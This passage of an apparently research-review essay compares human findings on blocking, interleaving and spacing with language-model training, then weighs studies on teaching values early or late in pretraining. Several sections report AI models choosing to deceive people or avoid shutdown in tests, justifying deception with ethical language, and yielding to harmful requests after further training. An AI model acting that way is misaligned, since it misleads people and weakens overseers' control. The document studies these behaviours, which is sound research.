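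## Blocking, interleaving and spaced repetition

Interleaving and spacing have stronger experimental support in people than easy-to-hard order does, so they are a better test of whether findings on human practice carry over to language models. Mixing topics helps in fine-tuning, but mainly because it prevents forgetting, whereas people seem to benefit from comparing neighbouring examples. The evidence that spacing helps language models is weaker. An early experiment found almost no benefit, and the largest recent gain comes from a method that also changes other things besides the gaps between repetitions.

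### When people learn better from blocks

People sometimes learn better from blocked examples than from interleaved ones. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) starts from two earlier experiments. In one, participants sorted lines into two categories. They learned better from blocked examples when a single feature, such as length, determined the category (d = 0.47), and from interleaved examples when the category depended on length and angle together, with no rule that is easy to put into words (d = 0.33).

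In the other experiment, each colored animal had a place on a five-by-five grid. The color gave one coordinate and the animal gave the other, so a person who had worked this out could place a blue alligator after seeing other blue animals and other alligators. Participants studied 9 of the 25 combinations. Of the 58 people who saw every animal in one color and then one animal in every color, or the reverse, 47 could place the rest, compared with 36 of the 60 who saw the nine in random order.

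Psychologists often explain such results with two separate mental systems, one that tests explicit rules and one that learns gradually. Russin and colleagues suggest that a single network can produce both patterns because it can learn in two ways. In-weight learning is ordinary training, which changes the network's weights. In-context learning is working out a task from examples in the current input, without any change to the weights, as a chatbot does when a user shows it a few solved cases.

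### Blocks in the input, mixing in the weights

They tested small transformers on text versions of both tasks. Some networks started from scratch, while others were first trained on 12,000 related tasks, which taught them to use the examples in their input. In a harder version of each task, both features affected every answer, so no simple rule worked. The table gives accuracies from an earlier version of the study, *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024).

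| Network | Task | Lines, blocked | Lines, interleaved | Animals, blocked | Animals, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, weights change | Simple rule | 50.0% | 100% | 44.6% | 100% |
| Practised, weights frozen | Simple rule | 99.1% | 88.9% | 100% | 23.3% |
| Practised, weights change | No simple rule | 61.8% | 100% | 63.0% | 100% |

Blocking worked better when the networks learned from their input with frozen weights, and interleaving worked better when they learned by changing their weights. The frozen networks answered questions about new examples, while the others answered questions about examples they had studied.

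When networks learned by updating their weights, interleaving worked better than blocking because blocking caused catastrophic forgetting. Accuracy on the first block fell while the network trained on the second. The lines task is an extreme case because each block contained only one category, so a network could get every item in a block right by always giving the same answer.

The two kinds of learning also interact. When the input shows a simple rule, the practised network answers correctly at once, so the loss is low and the weights hardly change. When there is no simple rule, the network makes mistakes, so the updates are larger and blocked training causes forgetting.

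The frozen-weight result is partly circular, because all 12,000 practice tasks had simple rules and blocked examples. When Russin and colleagues instead trained a network on the harder version of the animal task, it showed a blocking advantage on that version. Existing language models give better evidence, since nobody trained them for this task. Llama 2 scored 93.9% when the examples in its prompt were blocked and 83.0% when they were interleaved. GPT-3.5 scored 96.3% and 78.8%, but it had fewer trials and the difference was not statistically significant. Russin and colleagues suspect that the advantage arises because people tend to put related points next to each other when they write.

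Researchers varied the order of examples within each of a network's inputs separately from the order of its training updates. On an animal task with a simple rule, the network placed new animals well only if related examples came together in the input. Blocking the updates caused forgetting whenever the loss was high. Keeping related examples together in each input and shuffling the inputs avoided both problems. Developers already do something close to this when they shuffle whole documents, though the result comes from one small network design and one task.

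Applying the human findings directly to training would therefore mean blocking topics with simple rules, which would be a mistake because the networks trained from scratch forgot these topics as badly as the others. Interleaving topics without simple rules would be right, though possibly not for the reason it helps people. Russin and colleagues think forgetting may explain part of the human advantage too, but say researchers have yet to test this directly. Brunmair and Richter found a weaker interleaving effect when a delay separated the items, which points towards comparison instead.

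One of their results does resemble a desirable difficulty. They randomly stopped networks from reading some of the examples in the input. The networks then learned more slowly and made more mistakes, but later did better when they had to answer without any examples. This is close to the Bjorks' rule that easy recall adds little lasting strength. It is the best example in this area of a theory of human learning making the right prediction about networks for a similar reason. But the test only removed the examples, and did not check whether the learning survived further training on other material.

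### The same task for people and transformers

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, compared people and transformers more directly. Each trial showed pictures and numbers in a ring, and the learner had to give the number that went with one of the pictures. Learners could memorise each picture's number or learn the rule that the number was always three steps clockwise from the picture. Both people and transformers learned the rule when they saw a wide variety of pictures, and memorised when a few pictures were repeated often.

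When Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield mixed the two kinds of trial throughout training, about 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people learned both strategies. When they split the same mixture into two phases, the transformers lost the strategy from the first phase as they learned the second, whichever strategy came first. People who saw varied pictures first learned the rule better than people who saw repeated pictures first, and the two groups remembered individual pictures equally well.

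The human finding that variety should come first therefore did not carry over to these transformers. They had only two layers, and larger models may forget less. But the experiment shows that an order that works for people can fail in a network that responds to the data much as they do, because the network overwrites what it learned first.

### Mixing two skills in fine-tuning

In 761 fine-tuning runs, Chen and colleagues found no reliable answer to which of two mathematics topics should come first, but they did find a clear benefit from mixing them. For each of six pairs of topics, they compared a model trained on both topics shuffled together with models trained on one topic and then the other. Mixing raised the sum of the two accuracies by 0.048. The average gain was positive for all six pairs, and the individual gain was positive in 17 of the 18 combinations of pair and seed.

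That is about 2.4 percentage points per topic, roughly half the gain from doubling the number of problems on a topic. Most of the improvement came from less forgetting. Mixing raised accuracy by 4.3 points on the topic that the blocked models had learned first and by 1.3 points on the one they had learned last.

Chen and colleagues originally planned to score only the topic learned last, and on that measure they would have reported no detectable effect. Similarly, a developer who tests only the newest skill can easily miss the main drawback of blocking.

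Interleaving therefore helped, as predicted, but mostly for a different reason. The contrast explanation doesn't explain why the benefit fell mainly on whichever topic came first, because a learner who can't tell two kinds of problem apart should have trouble with both. Learning to tell them apart could explain the smaller gain on the last topic, but that gain was only just distinguishable from noise.

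### When the two halves disagree

Arrangement had a different effect when the data was inconsistent. Chen and colleagues randomly split a set of problems in half and wrote the answers as numerals in one half and as words in the other. Both conventions are correct, but a model can't follow both in one answer. In a second version, they added one to every answer in one half. The table shows how mixing changed the results of a model with 7 billion weights, compared with blocking. The last column is the share of accepted answers that used the final block's convention.

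| The two halves of the data | Change in total accuracy | Change in share using the last convention |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals in both | −0.010 | −0.005 |
| Numerals and words | +0.002 | −0.268 |
| True answers and answers plus one | −0.005 | −0.443 |
| Conflicting, with the convention stated in the input | 0.000 | −0.001 |

Each row averages eight seeds, and none of the changes in total accuracy is distinguishable from noise. When the data conflicted, the training order mainly determined which convention the model adopted, and blocked training led it to favor whichever came last. Stating the convention in each input removed this effect, because the two halves of the data no longer gave different answers to the same question.

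Chen and colleagues also trained on alternating blocks of different lengths, using the version with altered answers. Over a 27-fold range of block lengths, the share using the second convention stayed between 41% and 45%, close to the 41% under full shuffling. It rose to 49% when each block was a complete pass through one half of the data, and to 87% when the model finished with one half before starting the other. Mixing therefore doesn't have to be fine-grained to work. This fits poorly with an explanation based on contrasts between neighbouring examples, since long blocks contain few such contrasts, but the test measured which convention the model chose, not how well it told problems apart.

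People can handle this kind of conflict better when the material is blocked. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants predicted the next event in short stories set in a cafe or a bar. The stories shared the same events, but their order depended on the place. People who studied one place for a long stretch and then the other did much better on a final mixed test than people who alternated. A standard network did better with alternation, because blocking made it forget. In this case, it would be wrong to predict from the human result that blocking helps in ordinary network training.

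Lu and colleagues reproduced the human pattern with a network that infers which situation it is in and gives each situation its own internal signal. A label in the input serves a similar purpose for a language model, but it may not always be enough. In another simulation by Lu and colleagues, a standard network given a signal identifying each of four tasks still forgot earlier tasks badly under blocked training. That network was small and trained from scratch, whereas Chen and colleagues' model had been extensively pretrained, which may have helped it use the label.

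Developers may rarely meet clean conflicts of this kind. Chen and colleagues compared public mathematics datasets that share problems. The pair with the most differences in notation had them in about 2% of its shared problems. In a single dataset that lists some problems twice, the answers differed in value about 20 times as often as in notation. Shuffling or labelling would not fix the differences in value, because at least one of the answers is usually wrong.

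### Early evidence on spacing

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, ran an early test of spacing in a language model. They inserted a special batch of text into training, continued with ordinary text, and measured the share of the special batch's tokens that the model still predicted exactly. This share fell quickly, then more slowly, and levelled off at what they called the forgetting baseline.

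In a model with 125 million weights, training on the special batch several times in a row raised the baseline by about one percentage point. Spreading the repetitions out changed it by only about 0.1 percentage points, however far apart they were. That is no larger than the differences from moving a single exposure to another point in training.

This is the opposite of the human result. But Tirumala and colleagues ran the experiment only on their smallest model, and their measure may hide a benefit. They defined the baseline as the lowest level reached at any time. If they applied that definition across the whole spaced run, the baseline couldn't rise even if later repetitions helped.

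### Spaced repetition since 2022

Recent work mostly concerns replay, which mixes some old data into training on new data. The largest gains from scheduling replay come from *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026), which adapts SuperMemo-2, an algorithm for scheduling flashcards, to decide which texts a model sees at each update. The method converts the model's loss on a text into a recall score from 0 to 5. If the model keeps scoring 4 on a text, the gaps between reviews grow from 1 update to 6, then 15, then 38. A score below 3 resets the gap to 1.

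Researchers updated a model with 1.1 billion weights on new Wikipedia text, then asked it multiple-choice questions about old and new articles. The target for all three replay methods was one old text for every four new ones.

| Training | Old articles | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.3% | 13.1% |
| New text only | 11.7% | 17.0% |
| Replay at random | 25.2% | 13.6% |
| Replay of the hardest texts | 27.4% | 38.8% |
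| Spaced repetition | 49.0% | About 20% |

Atreya and colleagues conclude that the schedule itself produced the gain, but their other results make this doubtful. Under spaced repetition, accuracy on old articles was 49.6% when the proportion of old text was 20%, but only 23.6% at 5% and 23.4% at 35%. A method that works by timing reviews well should not depend so sharply on this proportion. Several scores are also well below 25%, the score expected from guessing if the questions have four options, like the MMLU questions they imitate. Some of the differences may therefore reflect whether the model could still answer in the right format. The error bars account for the choice of questions but not for variation between random seeds.

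The schedule also changes how often the model sees each text, because a badly remembered one comes back at the next update, which is closer to massed study than to spacing. A better control would repeat each text exactly as often as the algorithm did, but at random times.

*FOREVER* (2026) has a cleaner comparison because it kept the amount of replay the same and varied only the gaps. Gaps that widened during training consistently did better than equal or narrowing ones. Recency is an unlikely explanation, since narrowing gaps put more of the replay near the end. The paper attributes the result to forgetting that is fast at first and then slows, so that early reviews matter most. *MSSR* (2026) uses the same property of human memory to justify its replay schedule for fine-tuning. But the evidence for widening gaps in people is mixed. Karpicke and Roediger reported in 2007 that widening gaps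 helped short-term retention, while equal gaps were better in the long term.

Another proposal, from *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), is to repeat each training text at a fixed gap, just as the model begins to forget it. A shorter gap uses updates on text the model still remembers, while a longer one lets the model forget the text before seeing it again. This resembles the finding that people's retention rises and then falls as the gap between repetitions grows. The usual practice of shuffling all the repeats together doesn't control the gap, so some copies of a text land close together and others far apart.

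Any test of spacing also has to control for when the last repetition came. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) shows why with a simulated memory that stores items as lists of numbers and gradually corrupts them. Widely spaced items survived 99% of the time and massed items 23%, but only because the last copy of a spaced item was newer. In studies of people, experimenters usually measure the delay from the last study session, which removes this advantage. An equivalent test for a language model would vary the gap between two exposures to a text but keep the amount of other training text after the second exposure constant.

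How well a model retains a fact may depend more on how later facts are taught than on how that fact was taught. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others, using either a single repeated statement or varied examples for each. The model retained the first fact about 8% of the time when the later facts were taught with repeated statements, and 46% of the time when they were taught with varied examples. How the first fact was taught made almost no difference. Theories of spacing concentrate on how people study the material they want to keep, and none of those covered earlier would have predicted this result.

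The newer studies show that old material needs protecting during later training, and that the timing of replay can affect how well replay protects it. They don't yet overturn the 2022 result, because none isolates a lasting benefit from spacing the same number of exposures. If the result in *FOREVER* holds up, the theory of spacing will have made a correct prediction for a partly similar reason, since the benefit depends on forgetting in both people and models. But the result still wouldn't establish the Bjorks' main claim, that partial forgetting makes the next review more effective.

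### Separating forgetting from discrimination

For interleaving, an experiment could separate the two explanations by using topics that are easy to confuse. Permutations and combinations are a good pair, since both involve choosing items from a set and pupils often apply the wrong formula. Permutations and Pythagoras' theorem could serve as a pair that is hard to confuse. Each training input would contain two solved problems, with the model able to read the first while it learns from the second. Three arrangements would use the same problems equally often:

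| Arrangement | Within each input | Across updates |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Two problems from one topic | One topic, then the other |
| Shuffled | Two problems from one topic | Topics in random order |
| Contrasted | One problem from each topic | Random order |

The experimenter would then test the model on new problems twice, once as written and once with the method named. If forgetting is the whole explanation, shuffled training should beat blocked training, mainly on the topic that came first in the blocked order, and even when the question names the method. Contrasted training should do no better than shuffled training. If models also benefit in the way people seem to, contrasted training should beat shuffled training on the confusable pair, and that advantage should mostly disappear when the question names the method.

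Chen and colleagues' noise estimates suggest that their least stable comparison needs 12 runs. With 12 runs for each arrangement and pair, the experiment would take 72 fine-tuning runs, less than a tenth as many as they have already done.

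## Should values be taught from the start of training?

Developers usually teach a model values last, in the stages after pretraining that turn it into an assistant. Some researchers think values should come first, as they do for children, because values added at the end are easy to remove.

There is some evidence for teaching values from the start. In one experiment, comments about values improved a model's moral choices when they appeared throughout pretraining, but not when they appeared only at the end. Other experiments found that late or delayed training worked about as well or better, and none has shown that the earliest part of training has special influence.

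### Raising a model like a child

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) proposed bringing up a model "much like a child". Their article appeared in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* in February 2026. They would use an existing model to rewrite the pretraining text as the experiences of a single first-person narrator. *Moby Dick*, for example, would begin with that narrator sitting down to read it, and a kind grandfather would explain forestry while teaching the narrator to look after the land. They expect that a model trained this way would be less able to use its knowledge against its values, because it would have learned both together.

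The proposal makes two separate claims about order. The first is that training data should include text expressing the chosen values from the first token. The second is that moral lessons should run from simple to complex. In the proposal's example, a model first reads definitions of honesty, then historical cases of corruption, and finally dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.

Aydin and colleagues offer no experimental evidence for either claim. They warn against relying too much on comparisons with people, but point out that humans are the only generally intelligent beings anyone has raised to have values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objects that children's response to upbringing depends on inherited brain mechanisms that a model lacks.

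Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, trace this idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that researchers build a "child machine" and educate it. They also present a program that compares possible actions against ranked rules, such as protecting life before telling the truth. Their demonstration shows how the rules settle conflicts but doesn't test any order of training.

Comparisons with childhood favor different timings for teaching values. A post on the forum LessWrong, *does developmental cognitive psychology provide any hints*, suggests training a model heavily on truth-seeking first and starting other value training later. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars and tragedies, which is a reason to delay safety interventions. As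 with theories of classroom learning, the analogy predicts a result only once someone specifies which part of childhood they mean.

### Critical periods in image classifiers

A more technical argument for starting early comes from critical periods, the stretches of early life when experience has lasting effects. For example, kittens that can't use one eye during such a period may never see well with it.

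Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found something similar in image classifiers. They blurred the photographs for the first part of training, then trained every network for another 160 passes on clear ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never caught up, and its final error was up to three times as high. Blurring for 40 passes did the most damage around the 30th pass and little or none later. The effect also appeared at a constant learning rate, so a falling rate can't be the whole explanation.

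Later work found the same behavior in much simpler networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) links it to the number of layers, the structure of the data and competition between sources of information. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes a way to detect the critical period during a training run, so that developers can stop using compute-heavy training methods once the methods no longer help.

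But when Achille and colleagues turned the early photographs upside down or scrambled their labels, the networks recovered quickly after the change ended. Blur removes fine detail, so the early layers never learn to detect it, whereas scrambled labels change only what the network does with the details it detects. Values seem more like the labels, since they concern what a model does with what it knows. If so, these experiments suggest that late value training should work.

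Ordinary pretraining also exposes a model to morality, whereas blur hides detail. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that internal patterns separating five kinds of moral language from statements about ordinary social norms were already present after pretraining on web text. Later training changed these existing patterns. A model therefore starts later training able to recognise moral language, though that doesn't mean it will act morally.

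### The same comments, early or late

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the timing claim. Three of the people who proposed model raising also worked on this experiment.

The researchers took 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and selected every document that a classifier rated as harmful, plus an equal amount of harmless text. Together, these made up about a tenth of all documents. Another model, guided by a written constitution of values, wrote a first-person comment on each selected document. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

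The early model trained on each comment inside its document, wherever that document fell in the ordinary order. The late model trained on the same documents without comments, then on all the comments in midtraining. The documents appeared again in midtraining, but only the comments counted towards the loss, so the two models learned from exactly the same tokens. Both then had the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations written in a voice similar to that of the comments.

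One test used moral dilemmas with two options. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that someone has faked trial results for a life-saving drug, and can report the fraud or hide it so that patients keep the drug. The researchers measured how often the model preferred the risky option. They also tested how well it followed the constitution and whether people could get it to comply with harmful requests. The table shows the early model's advantage over the late one.

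| Test | 1.7 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion weights, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | About 4 points | 19 points |
| Harder questions about the constitution | About 7 points | 14 points |
| Resisting harmful requests | None: late as good or slightly better | None: late as good or slightly better |

At the larger scale, the early model also scored 18 points higher on the dilemmas than a model trained without comments. The late comments therefore did not improve moral choices, although they worked well for resisting harmful requests.

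The early advantage on dilemmas survived further training on chemistry lessons, though every model's choices got worse. It also persisted whether safety examples made up none of the fine-tuning conversations or 60% of them. Resistance to harmful requests was much easier to weaken. On one test, the success rate of such requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% after the chemistry training, and the early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing a few safety examples into the chemistry lessons restored the resistance.

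The 19-point gap is between one run with early comments and one run with late comments, so nobody knows how much of it is seed noise. The late comments also arrived while the learning rate was falling, which may have weakened their effect on the dilemmas. But the falling learning rate can't fully explain the gap, because the same comments had a strong effect on harmful requests.

The label "early" is also slightly misleading, because the early model was trained on comments throughout pretraining, including near the end. Its advantage could come from starting early, from spreading the comments over a long period, or from learning them while the learning rate was high, so a critical period is only one possible explanation.

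Minder and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of author, or personas, during pretraining, and that later training selects a mixture of them to be the assistant. The comments would then add one well-behaved persona. Consistent with this, the early model did better on the dilemmas only if its fine-tuning conversations resembled the comments. Most of the benefit disappeared after fine-tuning on ordinary answers to the same questions.

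That dependence is a problem for the comparison with a child. Aydin and colleagues hoped for values so tied to a model's knowledge that the model couldn't work without them, and such values shouldn't need a particular style of later training to bring them out. Still, pretraining had some lasting effect. When the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the early model still cited it 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning, while a model without comments never cited it.

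The results also support one detail of the model-raising proposal, its use of first-person comments. In smaller models, these comments clearly improved how well the model followed the constitution, while third-person comments helped little. But the fine-tuning answers used the first person too, so the match between the two stages may also explain the difference.

### Starting safety training partway through

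Sam and colleagues varied when safety training began. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text at first. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, they added three kinds of material: harmful documents rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and text with a special tag marking harmful content. They trained a fourth model only on safe text.

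They also generated answers in two ways. One was ordinary sampling. The other was a search that writes several possible answers at once and drops those where the model expects the harmful-content tag to come next. The best starting point depended on which method they used:

| How they tested the model | Safest starting point |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, before or after instruction training | 20% or 60% |
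| Ordinary sampling, after extra training on mathematics | About 20% |
| Search using the tag | 0% |
| Search using the tag, against automatically optimised attacks | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general knowledge before safety, since very early safety training might teach it only shallow rules. They suggest that the tag, by contrast, works best when the model has as long as possible to learn what it means. These explanations are plausible, but Sam and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results and present them as hypotheses.

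Models that started earlier also trained on more safety material. A model that started at 0% trained on the mixture with safety material for all 600 billion tokens, while one that started at 60% did so for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make models safer. Their reply is reasonable for ordinary sampling, where the model with the most material was not the safest. It is less convincing for the basic search using the tag, where the model with the most tagged text did best, as we would expect if only quantity mattered.

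Seed noise is a problem here too. The error bars for ordinary sampling appear to come from repeated answers by the same model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between pretraining runs.

An immediate start was not always best, which counts against the simplest version of the timing claim. But every model had safe text from the beginning, so the results don't show that developers should leave safety until after pretraining. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling before instruction training, which suggests that models need some exposure to harmful topics to learn how to handle them.

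### Stories about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories about AI influence how a model acts as an AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They mixed about 1% synthetic documents into some of the training text. In these documents, which included news articles, research papers and fiction, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well.

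The models then answered questions that offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. A pretrained model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without the stories and 9% of the time with them. The researchers had written the stories around these questions, so some improvement was unsurprising. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions with no matching stories.

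They next compared adding the stories throughout training, only in midtraining (the last 9%), or only in a short extra stage (the last 1%). Before fine-tuning and preference training, the later the stories came, the more they changed the model's choices. After those stages, the model with stories throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model with stories only in the last 1%. That difference is small given that each model was trained only once, and the model with stories throughout was trained on about ten times as many of them.

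Training on stories about badly behaved AI tests more directly whether early experience has special influence. If it does, adding these stories from the start should do lasting damage. Spreading them throughout training raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, but after fine-tuning and preference training, this model made fewer misaligned choices than the model with no added stories. Some of the damage lasted when the stories were added late. This pattern looks much more like a recency effect than a critical period.

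### Why the results differ

| Study | Value-related material | Equal amounts? | Which timing did better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | First-person comments on documents | Yes | Throughout for dilemmas; late as good or slightly better for harmful requests |
| Sam and colleagues | Rewritten text, refusals and warning tags | No, earlier starts had more | 0%, 20% or 60%, depending on the test |
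| Tice and colleagues | Stories about AI behaving well | No, throughout had about ten times more | Late before fine-tuning; nearly equal afterwards |

The findings disagree partly because the studies measured different things. Sam and colleagues tested how models respond to harmful requests, and Minder and colleagues also found no benefit from early comments when they tested this. Refusing a recognisable kind of request may be a fairly simple habit that a model can learn late and lose easily, while choosing well in an unfamiliar dilemma may depend on broader tendencies.

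That doesn't explain the nearly equal results in the study by Tice and colleagues, who also asked models to choose between actions. Unequal amounts of training material don't explain them either. The model given stories throughout training had far more material than the one given stories late, but did barely better. With equal amounts, late stories would probably do better, which would widen the disagreement with Minder and colleagues.

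Using a larger model and more text is not enough to produce an advantage from teaching values early. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, that advantage grew from 4 points in the smaller run to 19 in the larger one, which used both a larger model and more text. Tice and colleagues used larger models and slightly more text than that larger run, but found almost no advantage.

The most likely explanation is the match with later training. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on conversations in the same voice as the comments, and the early advantage on dilemmas depended on this match. Tice and colleagues used standard safety data, mostly about misuse such as toxic content, but tested for deception and power-seeking. After this training, the model given good stories throughout became slightly more misaligned. The poor match could have hidden an early advantage.

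Researchers could test this without pretraining new models, because Tice and colleagues have released theirs. They could fine-tune the early and late versions on conversations that resemble the stories, then check whether a gap appears between them. If it did, the match between the conversations and the stories would explain the disagreement. If not, the disagreement might come from the learning rate, which Tice and colleagues raised again before midtraining, or from their stories, which described situations much like those in the test.

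### Specialist data in pretraining

Similar timing effects appear with subjects unrelated to values. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) used three specialist datasets of 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs. Developers normally save such data for fine-tuning. Baek and colleagues also mixed it into pretraining, where it made up 1% to 5% of the text, and then fine-tuned on it as usual.

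After fine-tuning, the models with early exposure had only 0.8% to 2.0% lower loss on new specialist text than ordinary models, but they needed 1.4 to 1.75 times less pretraining to match the ordinary models' best result. They also forgot less general knowledge, and the benefit grew with model size. Replaying general text during fine-tuning helped the ordinary models, but they still did worse.

Baek and colleagues attribute the gain to less memorisation. During pretraining, general text surrounds each specialist document and keeps the model from memorising it, even after dozens of repeats. In fine-tuning, the model trains only on specialist documents, so it starts to overfit within about five passes. Models already trained on these documents during pretraining need less fine-tuning, which can stop before they overfit. Under this explanation, the gain depends on spreading the data out, and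 the first tokens have no special role.

The best timing also depended on how much music data there was. With 300 million tokens, mixing the music in from the beginning worked best. With 30 million, long runs repeated the music so often that the model overfitted, and adding it only in the last tenth of pretraining worked better. With 3 million, the model overfitted even when the music was added that late.

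If values behave like specialist subjects, a short constitution is too little text to repeat from the start of training, and developers would need many varied examples of the values it describes. Minder and colleagues had about 2.7 billion tokens of comments, all different, which may be one reason that spreading them out worked. But Baek and colleagues measured how well models predict specialist text, and a model could predict statements about honesty very well without being honest.

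### Do graded moral lessons help?

The discussion so far concerns when to train a model on material about values. The model-raising proposal's second claim, that moral lessons should run from simple to complex, remains almost untested. Minder and colleagues kept the ordinary document order, so a comment on a difficult ethical case could come before one on a simple lie. Tice and colleagues didn't order their stories by difficulty either. Sam and colleagues put general knowledge before harmful topics, but they didn't put easy moral questions first within their safety material.

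The nearest test is by Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They used preference training, with pairs of safe and unsafe answers, on three models with 8 to 9 billion weights. They started with versions whose safety training someone had removed. To rank the pairs of answers, they had the model write its own answer to each question and computed

m = similarity(own answer, safe answer) − similarity(own answer, unsafe answer)

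A high score means the model already answers much like the safe example, so that pair counted as easy. The table shows how often the trained models gave harmful responses, averaged over the three models and three tests on new kinds of request. Each model had three seeds.

| Training order | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Shuffled | 23.5% |
| Sorted from easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Three stages of rising difficulty, shuffled within each | 19.1% |
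| Growing pool, starting with the easiest pairs | 13.9% |
| Three stages, with a growing pool in each | 9.9% |

This is a good result for easy-to-hard order, and better controlled than most. In the cleanest comparison, sorting the data rather than shuffling it gained 4.2 points. The methods with larger gains also change things other than order. A growing pool shows the model the easiest pairs most often, and the staged methods update the reference model, an earlier copy that preference training keeps the new model close to.

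The main comparison doesn't include a hard-to-easy order, so some of the gain could come from grouping similar pairs or from ending with pairs the model still gets wrong. More importantly for the moral claim, the experiment defines an easy pair as one the model already handles well, so a subtle dilemma could come before an obvious wrong. The results therefore support using a curriculum in safety training, but they aren't evidence for starting with simple moral ideas.

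Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development offers a more natural way to order lessons. Kohlberg, an American psychologist, described six stages of moral reasoning, from avoiding punishment (Stage 1) through following rules and laws (Stage 4) to universal principles (Stage 6). He held that people go through the stages in order, without skipping any. A curriculum based on the theory would teach each stage before the next.

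Researchers have trained models with Kohlberg's stages, but not in that way. In *Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth*, Endo (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer a moral dilemma, rate its answer by stage, and write a new answer from a higher stage, then trained the model to prefer the new answers. In *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* (2026), Endo used 50 dilemmas and went straight to Stage 6. Reviewers scored the trained models on new dilemmas and counted deceptive answers to 40 prompts that gave the model a selfish goal and permission to deceive.

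| Model | Average moral stage, before and after | Deceptive answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in Japanese | 4.7, then 6.0 | 62.5%, then 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, in English | 4.9, then 6.0 | 45%, then 22.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 5.1, then 5.6 | Still high, at 87.5% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 4.8, then 5.7 | 22.5%, then 37.5% |

Every model's answers came to sound more principled, but only GPT-4o's behavior clearly improved. Deception rose in Qwen3, though not by a statistically significant amount, and some of its answers used ethical language to justify deceiving people. Endo suspects the training was too shallow for Llama 3 and Qwen3 because it adjusted only a small set of added weights.

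Endo's experiment doesn't show that Llama 3 and Qwen3 failed because they skipped the lower stages, as a follower of Kohlberg could claim, since GPT-4o skipped them too and no model took the stages in order for comparison. The scores are also a poor guide to where a curriculum should begin, because a language model can write in the style of an advanced stage simply because it was trained on a lot of moral philosophy. According to *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), most people reason at Stage 4 and very few at Stage 6, yet these models averaged almost 5 before Endo trained them.

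No published experiment appears to have trained a model on moral lessons ordered from simple to complex. Researchers could test whether the order matters by taking short, self-contained lessons that people have rated for complexity and inserting them at the same points in pretraining in rising, falling or random order. The rest of the text would stay the same. Rohde and Plaut's objection to starting small suggests that the order would make little difference, because a model can learn simple moral ideas first even from text that mixes them with complex ones.

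### An experiment to decide between early and late

A better test of timing would show models the same comments once each, but at different points in pretraining. One group would get them in the first 20% of the run, another between 35% and 55%, and a third between 70% and 90%. A fourth would get them spread evenly over the first 90%. The surrounding documents would stay in the same order. The learning rate would stay constant for the first 90% of the run, so late comments would no longer lead to smaller updates because of a falling rate. It would then fall while every model trained on the same ordinary text.

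The researchers would then fine-tune two copies of each model, one on conversations that match the comments and one on ordinary conversations. They would test moral dilemmas and harmful requests separately, before and after further training on an unrelated subject. The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Timing that should work best |
|---|---|
| Early experience has special influence | The first 20% |
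| A model needs general knowledge first | 35% to 55%, or later |
| Models retain recent text better | 70% to 90% |
| Values need practice alongside varied text | Spread over the first 90% |

If the first group did best, that would be strong evidence for raising models like children, because the effect of those comments would have had the most time to fade. If spreading the comments evenly worked best, developers would still have a reason to put values into pretraining, but it would be closer to the one Baek and colleagues give for specialist data.

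The models would need to be fairly large, since the early advantage on dilemmas was only about 4 points at the smaller scale. Three seeds for each timing would mean pretraining 12 models with 3 billion weights each, compared with the five versions Minder and colleagues trained at that size. Three runs per timing should reveal the 19-point gap, if it is real, as long as the standard deviation across seeds is no more than about 6 points.

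## Other teaching analogies in alignment: reasons, shielding and graded difficulty

Three more ideas in alignment resemble advice to parents and teachers: explain the reasons for good behavior, keep the learner away from bad material, and match difficulty to ability. The first two are mainly about what a model trains on, and only the third is mainly about order. As with the orderings, the question is whether a method that works on people also works on a model, and for the same reason.

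### Levers and machinery

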